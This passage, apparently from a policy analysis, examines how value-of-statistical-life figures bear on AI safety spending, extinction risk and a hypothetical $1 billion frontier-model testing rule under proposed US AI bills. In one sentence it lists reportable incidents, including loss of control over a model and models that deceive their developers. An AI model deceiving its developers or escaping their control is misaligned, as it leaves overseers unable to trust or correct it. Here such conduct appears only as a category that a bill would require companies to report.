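| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% |

Halving the VSL has the same effect as halving the risk, because the model multiplies the two. The disagreement between US agencies matters much less than the other inputs. With DOT's 2023 value of $13.2 million, the model gives an optimal share of about 18.7 percent. Experts disagree far more about the risk than the agencies do about the VSL. Better safety methods can lower the optimal share because reducing the risk then costs less, as in the row where spending a year's GDP removes 80 percent of the removable risk.

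The result is less robust than it looks in the table. If the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, optimal spending drops from 15.8 percent of GDP to zero. The same happens if spending is only a fifth as effective as in the baseline, or if only a tenth of the risk can be removed.

To deal with this uncertainty, Jones ran the model 10 million times, randomly drawing the risk from 0 to 2 percent, the VSL from $5 million to $15 million, and the share of the risk that could be removed from 0 to 100 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. When the risk could be as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent. In a Stanford business school article, Gilson (2026) reports Jones's conclusion that spending should be at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

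These averages reflect the ranges that Jones chose. Jones treats every level of effectiveness, from useless to nearly perfect, as equally likely. This is a way of admitting ignorance, but it also assumes that spending probably works fairly well.

### An apparent mismatch between costs and benefits

The baseline optimum fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. Spending 15.8 percent of income for ten years costs 1.58 years' income, which is about $88,000 per person even at the lower consumption figure. This spending reduces the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life.

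The problem seems to lie in the units. The model counts ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year's consumption when weighing the value of life against the consumption that people give up. Counting costs and benefits in this uneven way reproduces Jones's 15.8 percent exactly.

If both cover ten years, the optimal share in the baseline is zero. Safety spending initially reduces risk at a rate of 0.35 percentage points for each year's GDP spent. Jones's value of life, adjusted for the ten-year wait, is about 122 years' consumption, and 0.35 percent of that is 0.42 years, so the first dollar of safety spending would buy about 42 cents of benefit. The same correction lowers the 1.8 percent bound to 0.18 percent of consumption, because the $1,000 per person is the total for ten years, or $100 a year. The average of 8.1 percent must also be too high.

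The corrected model can still support heavy spending if the risk is greater. Optimal spending rises above zero once the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. At 5 percent, the lower of the survey medians, it is about 8 percent of income a year for ten years, though the question those researchers answered wasn't limited to the next decade.

Whether a smaller budget is justified depends heavily on how effective the spending is. In slides from August 2025, Jones called it "straightforward" to justify spending a third of one percent of GDP, or $100 billion. If only the roughly 340 million Americans are counted, that spending breaks even at a $10 million VSL if it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 34,000. At DOT's $14.2 million, a reduction of 1 in 48,000 is enough. In Jones's baseline, the spending would lower the chance by only about 1 in 90,000, so its benefits would fall short of its cost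 at either VSL, but they would exceed it at both if the spending were three times as effective.

Nobody can estimate the effectiveness of AI safety spending to within a factor of three. The first $100 billion could plausibly do much better than the baseline implies, because researchers would fund the most promising work first. The model hardly allows for this, since its first billion dollars removes almost the same amount of risk as its hundredth. How much better early spending would do is a question about AI research, which can't be answered by choosing a different VSL.

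### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach a similar conclusion with simpler arithmetic and a smaller budget. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Drawing on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, they put the risk over the next century at 10 percent from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 5 percent from nuclear war. If that risk is spread evenly over time, each American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

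They propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and, they think, would reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation deliberately uses unfavourable assumptions:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's people, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 statistical lives.
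3. At $7 million each, the low end of DOT's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7 percent a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion.

The package passes a cost-benefit test, and about 80 percent of the benefit goes to people who are already alive. At DOT's current value of $14.2 million per statistical life, the benefit would be $1.3 trillion. With what Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic inputs, including a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

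The weak step is again the claim about how effective the package would be. To defend the figure of 0.1 points, they ask the reader to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. That may be right, but they offer it as a plausible judgement rather than an estimate from evidence. With their cautious VSL and discount rate, the package breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 points, or 1 in 1,600, so the margin for error is small.

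A package can also pass a cost-benefit test even if some of its parts would fail on their own. Nearly all of the money would go to biosecurity, including about $122 billion for a network that monitors waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance would cost at most $10 billion. On the same cautious assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it reduced the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000, a much smaller reduction than the package as a whole would need.

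The argument is weaker for smaller countries and for those with lower official VSLs. Britain has 69 million people and a VSL of about $2.6 million, so if it paid for the whole package alone, its benefit would be roughly $50 billion, an eighth of the cost. Shulman and Thornley respond that countries should share the cost, since each benefits from what the others spend. This is sensible, but it makes the result depend on an international agreement.

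### When AI's benefits justify the risk

Shulman and Thornley, like Jones in his spending model, ask how much to pay for safety and leave aside what people would lose if AI arrived later or not at all. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, had dealt with that question using the same kind of value of life. He supposed that AI would raise economic growth to 10 percent a year but bring a constant yearly chance of extinction. Society should keep using it as long as:

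value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly risk

A VSL of $10 million spread over forty years gives $250,000 per year of life, about six times the $40,000 Jones used for annual consumption. That ratio is the left side of Jones's condition. If the yearly extinction risk is 1 percent, the right side is 10, so using AI is worthwhile. As people grow richer, they value their lives more relative to consumption, so the left side rises and eventually exceeds the right side, at which point they should stop using AI.

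How long society should run AI before stopping depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, where doubling anyone's consumption adds the same amount of well-being, the optimum is 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the chance of extinction over that period is one in three. With somewhat stronger risk aversion, the same as in Jones's later model, the optimum is 4.5 years, with consumption up 57 percent and a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2 percent, society should not use AI at all.

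That last result is sensitive to the inputs. In his 2025 paper, Jones put consumption at $56,000 instead of $40,000, which lowers the left side from 6 to about 4.5. AI then passes the test even at a yearly risk of 2 percent, and people with logarithmic utility would accept about a 10 percent chance of extinction. With DOT's VSL of $14.2 million and consumption of $61,000, the left side is 5.8 and AI fails again, so the choice of VSL does change the answer here.

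Medical progress raises the acceptable extinction risk more than extra consumption does. In Jones's model, if AI cured diseases and halved death rates, even quite risk-averse people would accept a 25 percent chance of extinction. This is because extra consumption is worth less to people as they get richer, while extra years of life keep their value. For an individual who cares only about survival, dying of cancer and dying in an AI disaster are equally bad, so a large enough cut in the risk of one can offset the risk of the other.

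The same high VSL could therefore support a regulator's case for delaying AI or a company's case for speeding it up. The company's case is weaker if society can have most of the medical benefits a few years later at much lower risk. Jones's more recent paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), argues that the gains will come slowly, because growth depends on many tasks that AI can't yet do, while the harm may come early, because a bad actor needs only one point of failure. If AI raised growth to 5 percent instead of 10, with a yearly risk of 1 percent, it would fail the test at Jones's original values.

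### Stretching a value for small risks

All of these calculations apply a VSL to a large risk, although few people could afford to pay for large cuts in risk at the same rate as small ones. To test how much this matters, we can use Martin and Pindyck's *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2020), which calculates what loss of consumption would be as bad as a pandemic that kills part of the population at random. The table compares simple multiplication with their formula, which accounts for how much more each dollar matters as people become poorer. Both calculations use their average VSL of seven times lifetime consumption and the same risk aversion as Jones's spending model.

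| Chance of death | Simple multiplication | Martin and Pindyck's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% of lifetime consumption | 0.7% |
| 1% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 35% | 26% |
| 10% | 70% | 41% |
| 50% | 350% | 78% |

Multiplying the value of a statistical life by the risk of extinction produces only a small error when the risk is 1 percent. At 10 percent, an estimate many AI researchers would consider reasonable, it overstates willingness to pay by about 70 percent, and at 50 percent the result is impossible. Jones's spending model limits this problem because people in it can't spend more than their income, but his $100,000 figure comes from simple multiplication.

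Other evidence suggests that the error could be larger. Martin and Pindyck cite a 2018 study by Hugonnier and colleagues, who used data on health and insurance spending to estimate both an ordinary VSL ($8.4 million) and what a person would pay to avoid certain death (only $447,000). If both estimates are right, multiplying the VSL by a 1 percent risk implies that people would pay $84,000 to remove that risk, nearly a fifth of what they would pay to avoid certain death.

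Valuing every American at the usual VSL also gives a strange total, about $3,000 trillion, or roughly four times the present value of US GDP over the next forty years. Martin and Pindyck conclude that adding up VSLs overstates what society would pay when many lives are at stake. But when they cut the VSL from seven times lifetime consumption to two or three times, they still found that avoiding pandemics was worth 4 to 9 percent of consumption every year. A critic who thinks the VSL is more than double what it should be for catastrophes could therefore still conclude that governments spend too little on preventing them.

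They also show that it is a mistake to value each catastrophe separately and add the results. Money spent on preventing pandemics isn't available for AI safety, so people would pay less to avoid both dangers together than the sum of what they would pay to avoid each alone. But each danger also makes people willing to pay more to avoid the other. An agency that analyses AI in isolation can therefore set its budget too high or too low.

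In a 2009 paper on climate catastrophe, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the expected loss is infinite if the probability of very bad outcomes doesn't fall fast enough as they get worse, and if people are averse enough to losing their last bit of consumption. By that calculation, society should give up almost everything for a slightly lower risk. Any finite answer depends on the limit the analyst sets on how bad outcomes can get. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result needs special assumptions about both the probabilities and people's preferences, and doesn't hold for catastrophic risks in general.

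Jones avoids infinite losses by giving death a fixed value, and Martin and Pindyck avoid them by tying the loss from each death to the VSL. Both choices are reasonable, since people accept small risks of death for money. But the VSL then determines how bad extinction is in these models, even though it is estimated from the choices and answers of workers and survey respondents who were thinking about falls, crashes and illness.

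### Future people and a world with nobody left

The VSL reflects choices people make about risks when others would survive them to inherit their wealth, take over their work, and have children. In Martin and Pindyck's model, the inheritance offsets part of the loss from a death. After extinction nobody inherits, so a VSL measured from ordinary risks probably understates how much people would pay to avoid extinction. The limit that wealth puts on payments works in the opposite direction, and nobody has measured either effect for extinction.

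The usual justification for cost-benefit analysis is that the winners from a policy could compensate the losers and still be better off. This is also hard to apply to extinction, which would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation. Compensation can be paid in advance, as it is when workers earn extra for dangerous jobs, but those workers can refuse the job, and AI companies do not pay everyone on Earth in advance for the risk they create.

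A larger omission is everyone who would have lived later. No VSL includes them, because the estimates come from the job choices and survey answers of living people. Jones tests the effect by adding one future generation as large as today's population. He values each of its members at twice the figure for a 40-year-old, since they would have their whole lives ahead of them. This triples what is at stake and raises the optimal share from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. Counting a hundred generations would far outweigh every other input, including the VSL.

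Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, often argue this way. Shulman and Thornley sympathize with the movement but advise against using the argument in government. Many people reject its premise that the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss. The argument would also justify extreme sacrifices today for a minute reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley note that the judge Richard Posner made a similar point in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. Posner objected to giving the future unlimited weight, but he was an early advocate of applying cost-benefit analysis to such disasters.

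Shulman and Thornley's alternative is to count what people alive today would pay for the sake of future generations. If each American would give $5 a year, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation. Economists usually leave this kind of altruism out of cost-benefit analysis, because altruists care about the costs to others as well as the benefits, and the two can cancel out. Shulman and Thornley reply that future generations won't pay for today's refuges, so they bear no cost that could cancel the benefit.

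The $5 is only an illustration, and survey answers about extinction change easily. In one survey, 23 percent of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that nearly wipes out humanity. The share rose to 50 percent when the researchers prompted people to think about the long-term consequences.

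## One frontier-AI safety rule costed with each agency's figure

Estimates of extinction risk bear on how much a whole country should spend on AI safety, but a regulator usually has to decide whether one rule is worth its cost. Suppose the US Department of Commerce wants the largest AI developers to hire outside evaluators, let them test every new model, and fix the dangers they find, and that this would cost the industry $1 billion a year. With HHS's central value of a statistical life, $14.1 million, the rule breaks even if it prevents 71 deaths a year. The break-even number is 152 with HHS's low value and 47 with its high value.

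### Who would have to choose a value

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills from members of Congress that would create an AI regulator inside the Commerce Department. None was law in early December 2026. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce secretary block models that seem unacceptably dangerous. Its sponsors released an outline in November and were still asking experts about the wording (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

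The July version of the FRONTIER Act is the clearest about who would do the analysis. It assigns the rulemaking to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). The under secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, with public comment on each. That is too little time to produce original research on the VSL. EPA has been trying to replace its own value since 2004, so the under secretary would almost certainly borrow an existing one.

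The regulator would have to weigh costs and benefits even if the final law didn't require it. As part of a cabinet department, it would have to follow Executive Order 12866 and send its major rules to OIRA. The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 also generally requires a cost-benefit analysis before an agency makes companies spend more than a set amount in a year. Kearsley puts that amount at about $193 million, less than a fifth of what this rule would cost. The agency must also pick the cheapest, most cost-effective or least burdensome option that achieves the rule's objectives, or explain why it didn't.

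These duties apply to rules, not to decisions to approve or halt a single model, so a regulator with the powers in the MONITOR or SAFE bills could make its most important decisions without publishing any estimate of lives saved.

### The benefit test in the July FRONTIER Act

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), contains its own balancing test. It defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Private evaluators, which the bill calls independent verification organizations, would apply this standard. The under secretary could license an evaluator only if its methods were adequate to ensure that models met the standard. An evaluator would lose its licence if a model it had verified fell short, unless it had reported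 the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

To compare benefits in dollars with a risk of death, an evaluator needs something like a VSL. Suppose a model would bring $2 billion a year in benefits but has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills one million Americans. That is an average of 100 deaths a year, valued at $1.41 billion using HHS's central VSL and $2.15 billion using its high one. The model would pass at the central value but fail at the high one, so two evaluators could reach different conclusions from the same evidence, much as DOT and EPA can about a safety rule. The regulator could prevent this by prescribing a value, since the bill lets it set minimum requirements for assessments.

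The test also differs from an ordinary cost-benefit test of a safety measure. Suppose a safeguard that costs $300 million a year would halve the risk in the example. At the central value, it would prevent deaths worth $705 million, so it would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. But the model already meets the bill's standard without it. The more useful a model is, the more danger the standard allows, even when the danger could be removed at little cost. Trahan has since revised the bill, so this definition may no longer apply.

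### The rule under each value

Dividing the break-even number of deaths by the size of a disaster gives the required cut in its yearly probability. For one that kills a million Americans:

required cut = $1 billion ÷ ($14.1 million × 1,000,000) = 7.1 in 100,000

The table counts only American deaths, as the 2003 version of Circular A-4 requires for the main analysis.

| Value | VSL, 2025 dollars | Deaths to prevent each year | Required cut in yearly probability |
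|---|---|---|---|
| HHS, high | $21.5 million | 47 | 4.7 in 100,000 |
| DOT | $14.2 million | 70 | 7.0 in 100,000 |
| HHS, central | $14.1 million | 71 | 7.1 in 100,000 |
| EPA, default | about $11.8 million | 85 | 8.5 in 100,000 |
| HHS, low | $6.6 million | 152 | 15 in 100,000 |
| Britain | about $2.9 million | 350 | 35 in 100,000 |

EPA's and Britain's values are the earlier 2022 figures adjusted for US inflation. EPA's analysts would normally also adjust for income growth, which would lower the agency's number to about 75 deaths. If the regulator followed the NRC in averaging DOT's and EPA's values, it would get 77 deaths.

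Switching between the US agencies' main values therefore changes the number of deaths the rule must prevent to justify its cost by only about 15 a year. That would matter only if the rule's costs and benefits were nearly equal. HHS's own range matters much more, and a British regulator would need the same rule, at the same cost, to prevent five times as many deaths as an American one would.

Using the VSL is easier to justify here than in the calculations about extinction. The rule costs about $3 a year for each of 340 million Americans and needs to lower each person's yearly risk of death by about 1 in 5 million. People make choices about payments and risks of that size, or smaller payments for larger risks, so the analyst isn't applying the VSL to a large change in anyone's chance of survival.

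Errors in the other inputs could easily matter more than the choice of agency. If compliance costs $2 billion instead of $1 billion, every number of deaths in the table doubles. Labour costs alone could be off by that much. When HHS analysts have no better data, the department tells them to double a worker's hourly wage to cover benefits and overheads. On that basis, $1 billion would pay for about 1,200 full-time specialists earning $200 an hour, and nobody yet knows whether the evaluators would need half or twice that many.

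The table also leaves out injuries and property damage. In the DHS analysis of border documents, deaths made up 52 to 66 percent of the expected damage from terrorism. If an AI disaster did damage in the same proportions, the required cut at HHS's central value would fall from 7.1 in 100,000 to between 3.7 and 4.7 in 100,000. That change is at least as large as the one from switching to HHS's high value.

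### Statutory thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion

AI laws already contain numbers that look like valuations. The July FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has circulated a draft federal bill with the same two numbers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) cites Politico as saying that the wording mirrors California's AI laws, including SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier models.

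Dividing $1 billion by 50 gives $20 million per person, which falls inside HHS's range only by coincidence. The threshold counts a serious injury the same as a death, whereas DOT values a serious injury at about a tenth of a death. With DOT's values, 51 deaths are worth $724 million and 51 serious injuries about $76 million. Either would meet the threshold, but property damage would have to reach $1 billion.

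The thresholds also contain no numerical probability, and valuing a risk requires one. At DOT's value, preventing a 10 percent chance of 51 deaths is worth $72 million and preventing a 0.1 percent chance is worth $0.7 million, but a lawyer could argue that both risks are "material". Legislators chose the numbers to decide which dangers a law covers. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier-AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Such laws need to separate the harms that companies must plan for from those they can leave to other laws. In Anthropic's draft, the numbers also limit the government's power, since it could block a model only if the risk met the threshold and was imminent.

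A $1 billion rule would be hard to justify by preventing small disasters alone. At DOT's value, it would have to prevent about 1.4 incidents of 51 deaths every year. The case for it depends on preventing much larger disasters, or many smaller harms that fall below the threshold.

### How far the risk estimates differ

The break-even number is useful only if someone can judge whether the rule is likely to achieve it, which depends on how much risk there is to remove. In 2022, more than 200 people took part in a four-month forecasting tournament on catastrophic risks. Some were experts in the relevant fields and others were "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. A forum post, *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, reports their estimates of the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year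 period. The superforecasters put it at 0.01 percent by 2030 and 0.73 percent by 2050, while the experts put it at 0.35 percent and 5 percent.

If such a disaster killed a tenth of Americans, or 34 million people, the $1 billion rule would need to lower the disaster's yearly probability by about 2 in a million to break even at HHS's central value. The next table shows what share of the risk the rule would have to remove, with each forecast spread evenly over the years it covers.

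| Forecast | Average yearly risk | At HHS's low value | At HHS's central value | At HHS's high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, to 2030 | 1 in 80,000 | 36% | 17% | 11% |
| Experts, to 2030 | 1 in 2,300 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Superforecasters, to 2050 | 1 in 3,800 | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Experts, to 2050 | 1 in 560 | 0.25% | 0.12% | 0.08% |

The share of the risk that the rule must remove changes by a factor of 3.3 between HHS's low and high values. It changes more between the superforecasters' and experts' risk estimates, by a factor of 35 for 2030 and about 7 for 2050. For 2030, the rule would have to remove a sixth of the risk under the superforecasters' estimate, which a regulator might doubt any testing rule could do, but only half of one percent under the experts' estimate, which might seem easy.

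The forecasts are four years old and predate most of AI's recent progress, so the low estimates for 2030 are less reliable than the rest. They also cover only disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity, and a higher death toll would make the rule easier to justify. Discounting makes it harder to justify. The post discounts every prevented death as if it would have happened at the end of the period, and values a 1 percent cut in the risk by 2050 at $8.4 billion for the United States, using a VSL of $7 million. Divided evenly over 28 years, that is about $300 million a year. At HHS's central value it would be about $600 million, so the $1 billion rule would have to remove about 1.7 percent of the risk the superforecasters estimated, instead of 0.8 percent.

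The rule's estimated value depends more on whose deaths the regulator counts than on which agency's figure it uses. According to the same post, the 1 percent cut would be worth about $217 billion, or 26 times the domestic total, if every death in the world were counted at the American value.

### Building up a probability from scenarios

Forecasting tournaments give one number for all AI disasters combined, and a regulator can't tell from that number which dangers a testing rule would reduce. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts can't list the possible disasters from frontier AI, let alone estimate their probabilities, and that they tend to imagine only ones that resemble the past. A drug regulator, by contrast, knows what liver damage looks like and has to work out how often a new drug causes it.

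Their proposal borrows from terrorism insurance. The US government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, complete with street corner, wind direction and quantity of explosive. Carpenter and colleagues want one team to keep writing AI scenarios in similar detail, and a separate team of insurance underwriters to estimate how often each would happen and what it would cost. In the simplest version of their model, total losses over a period are the sum of the losses from each event, so the expected yearly loss is:

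expected number of events per year × average loss per event

An invented example shows how a regulator could use this. Suppose the underwriters expect an AI-run cyberattack on hospitals that kills 500 people once every 20 years, and an AI-assisted pathogen that kills 200,000 Americans once every 2,000 years. Together these average 125 deaths a year. If the $1 billion rule would prevent half of them, it saves an average of 62.5 lives a year, too few to justify its cost at HHS's central value but enough at its high value. If the underwriters think the pathogen is twice as likely, the rule saves about 112 lives a year, enough to justify its cost at every US value in the table except HHS's low one.

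Using scenarios instead of a single forecast lets people argue about the parts. A biologist can challenge the pathogen scenario without having an opinion on hospital computers. Carpenter and colleagues also expect detailed scenarios to restrain excessive fear, because a story with many specific steps is often less likely than it first seems. But the underwriters would still rely mainly on judgement. Insurers lose money when they misprice terrorism, so they have more reason to be careful than underwriters who only advise a regulator would.

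Incident reports could give them some data. The July FRONTIER Act would require companies to report four kinds of "critical safety incident", and *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three require no harm: stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), loss of control over a model, and models that deceive their developers in ways that raise the risk of catastrophe. Counting these near misses would not reveal the chance of a million deaths, but a rising count would be a reason to raise the estimate.

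### Deaths caused by delay

A safety rule can also lead to deaths if it holds back uses of AI that would have saved lives. An analysis should value those deaths at the same VSL. Suppose that medical advances from new AI models save lives, and that the number saved annually grows by 1,000 each year. A rule that delayed every model by a month would then lead to about 83 more deaths a year. To break even at HHS's central value, the rule would have to prevent 154 deaths a year, 71 to cover the $1 billion and 83 to offset the delay.

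Counting the month's delay makes the choice of VSL less important. Lives lost and lives saved cancel one for one at any VSL, so the VSL affects only the dollar part of the cost. With the delay, the break-even number is 235 deaths at HHS's low value and 130 at its high value. The larger number is 1.8 times the smaller, compared with 3.3 times without the delay. If delay is the main cost of AI rules, as some of their opponents argue, agencies' disagreement about the VSL has little effect on the result.

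The figure of 1,000 lives is an assumption, and the true number could be far higher or close to zero. The estimate should include only lives that depend on models the rule covers. The July FRONTIER Act applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a measure of total computing), so a small specialised system that reads X-rays could go ahead, while a hospital assistant built on the newest frontier model might have to wait. Testing may cause no delay if it runs alongside the developer's own preparations. A new drug still needs clinical trials, so delaying a model by a month at the start of the process need not delay the patient's treatment by a month.

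Deaths from delay are also easier to believe in than deaths from a disaster that has never happened, because doctors already see the diseases. This difference is a reason to estimate both as carefully as possible, but it doesn't make a death from cancer worth more than an equally likely death from an engineered virus.

### Which value the regulator should use

HHS's values look like the best choice. Its central value rests on newer research than EPA's and is almost identical to DOT's. DOT's averaging method is sounder, but HHS projects its low, central and high values years ahead, which suits a rule whose benefits may come late. A regulator that expected most of the prevented deaths to fall in 2030 could use HHS's $14.8 million for that year without doing its own calculation.

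A single government-wide value, like Canada's, would stop agencies from choosing whichever value makes a rule look better. The Commerce Department can't impose one on other agencies; only OMB or Congress could. A bad value would also do more damage if every agency had to use it than if only one did. The AI regulator can get much of the benefit by announcing its own value before it estimates the cost of any rule. That would also address the kind of suspicion the CPSC faced over its higher value for children.

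A premium for catastrophic deaths is harder to defend because the surveys on terrorism and accidents found little support for it. As a sensitivity test, doubling HHS's central value to $28.2 million would lower the break-even point to 35 deaths prevented a year, which is equivalent to cutting the annual chance of a million deaths by 3.5 in 100,000.

The remaining option is a break-even analysis with no probability estimate, in which the regulator publishes the required cut in risk and lets readers decide whether the rule will achieve it. This avoids the most disputed number, but readers can't judge a required cut of 7 in 100,000 without knowing the existing risk. The rule would have to remove most of a risk of 10 in 100,000, but less than one percent of a risk of 1,000 in 100,000.

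The evidence therefore favours a break-even analysis that uses HHS's three values and compares the results with several published estimates of the risk. The regulator could then say which estimates, if true, would make the rule worthwhile. An official who approved the rule would be making a public judgement about the probability of disaster, which others could dispute.

### Dangers that no agency analyses

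All of this assumes that an agency proposes the rule. If none does, nobody calculates its benefits. In *Catastrophic Risk Review* (Institute for Law & AI, 2022), the legal scholar Michael Livermore considers this the main failure of cost-benefit analysis for catastrophic risks. OIRA can stop or improve a bad rule, but it has little say over which problems agencies take up, so a decision to do nothing about a danger normally escapes review. Courts also examine what agencies do far more closely than what they fail to do.

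Livermore gives several reasons to expect neglect. In 2022 no agency had taken the lead on advanced AI. Most of the people a global disaster would harm can't vote in US elections, because they live abroad or aren't born yet. People also tend to ignore very small probabilities, even when they add up over time. For example, a 1-in-a-million yearly chance of an asteroid strike comes to about 5 percent over 50,000 years.

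Livermore proposes a review, led by OIRA and ordered by the president, that would search the whole government for worthwhile ways to reduce catastrophic risks. Agencies would take part through a coordinating group, and the public would have at least one chance to comment. The review could recommend rules, research funding or new laws, and update the guidance on how to value catastrophes. After working through the backlog, OIRA would repeat the review periodically. Livermore wants it to look for the largest net benefits instead of following a precautionary principle, since OIRA's staff already work that way.

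OIRA has done similar things before. Under President George W. Bush, it sent agencies about a dozen "prompt letters" suggesting action, including one that urged the FDA to proceed with trans fat labels on food. Under President Obama, it had agencies re-examine their existing rules, which produced several hundred proposals with projected savings of billions of dollars. Livermore admits that nobody can be sure these efforts were the best use of the agencies' time. He also warns that OIRA is already understaffed and would need more money for the review.

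The proposal is a sensible answer to the problem he describes, and Congress could now solve part of that problem for AI by giving the job to Commerce with fixed deadlines. But if one president created the review, the next could end it, as happened with the 2023 version of Circular A-4. The review would also face the current requirement to offset the costs of new rules, however large their benefits. Livermore criticised an earlier, milder version of that policy, which required agencies to repeal two rules for each new one.

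He is less convincing when he treats methods as secondary. OIRA could start work on asteroids at once because astronomers can supply a probability, but for AI, the reviewers would first have to decide whose estimate of the risk to use, which is a question of method.

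## Why the figures differ and whether that weakens the case for AI safety rules

A company fighting a $1 billion AI testing rule could point out that US agencies disagree on what preventing a death is worth. How much that weakens the case for the rule depends partly on why they disagree. Some differences exist because the people at risk or the laws differ, while others would disappear if every agency had the same data and updated its value on the same day. The table sorts the main cases by cause.

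| Cause | Example | Effect on the value | Defensible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies chosen | DOT changed its list of studies in 2013 | Rose by 44% | Partly: the newer risk data are better, but DOT also dropped two results for being too high |
| Date of the evidence | New Zealand replaced an old survey in 2023 | Rose 2.6-fold | No: the old value was out of date |
| Income elasticity | Economists value deaths in a country with a tenth of US income | $5.6 million at 0.4, $0.45 million at 1.5 | Partly: poorer people can pay less, but few studies show how much less |
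| Population at risk | The CPSC doubled its value for children in 2024 | Rose from $13 million to $26 million | In principle, though the evidence was thin |
| Legal setting | An executive order put the CPSC under OMB's guidance in 2025 | Returned to one value for all ages | Yes, if the order is lawful |
| Political choice | EPA abandoned its lower value for older people in 2003 | Ended a discount of more than a third | Yes, as an open ethical choice |

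Differences in income explain about half of the gap between DOT's value and Britain's, and much of the rest probably comes from Britain's use of a small survey from the 1990s.

### The $1.8 million between EPA and DOT

For 2022, EPA's default is $10.7 million and DOT's value is $12.5 million. The gap must come from the evidence each agency uses and how it updates that evidence. The population at risk doesn't explain it, because both agencies use one value for all ages and incomes. Nor does the law, because Circular A-4 lets each agency choose its own value. The next table shows what EPA's value would be if the agency changed one part of its method.

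| Change to EPA's method | EPA's value | Compared with DOT's |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10.7 million | $1.8 million lower |
| Add income growth at EPA's usual elasticity | about $12.7 million | $0.2 million higher |
| Add income growth at an elasticity of 1.0 | about $17 million | about $4 million higher |
| Leave out surveys, as DOT does | $11.7 million | $0.8 million lower |
| Leave out six estimates from other countries | $11.3 million | $1.2 million lower |
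| Leave out results above $20 million | $8.2 million | $4.3 million lower |
| Correct for selective publication | about $6 million | about $6 million lower |

*The Value of Statistical Life: A Meta-Analysis of Meta-Analyses* (Banzhaf 2022), the source for the second row, puts EPA's estimate at $9.4 million in 2019 dollars when adjusted only for inflation, and at $11.2 million when also adjusted for income growth. The same 19 percent increase would raise EPA's published default from $10.7 million to about $12.7 million, so leaving out income growth slightly more than accounts for the gap with DOT. With income growth included, the 2013 value in EPA's 2016 white paper was also slightly above DOT's. This part of the disagreement is accidental, since EPA's analysts routinely make the income adjustment that the published default omits.

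The larger effects in the table point in opposite directions. Viscusi reports that wage studies with older, poorer data on workplace deaths may overstate the VSL by 70 to 80 percent because researchers publish selectively. Correcting for that would nearly halve EPA's figure. Using DOT's elasticity with EPA's measure of income, GDP per person, would raise the figure by more than half. The two published values are close partly by luck, so their closeness is poor evidence that either is right. Cropper and colleagues think the newer US studies are good enough to replace EPA's estimate, but a replacement could easily be further from DOT's value than the current estimate is.

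### Lives that better spending could save

Economists dislike inconsistent values mainly because they can lead to more deaths. If one agency tightens its rules until preventing one more death costs $14 million, and another stops at $7 million, moving $14 million from the first to the second would lose one life and save two. With the 2022 values, moving $125 million from DOT's costliest measures to EPA's would lose 10 lives and save between 11 and 12.

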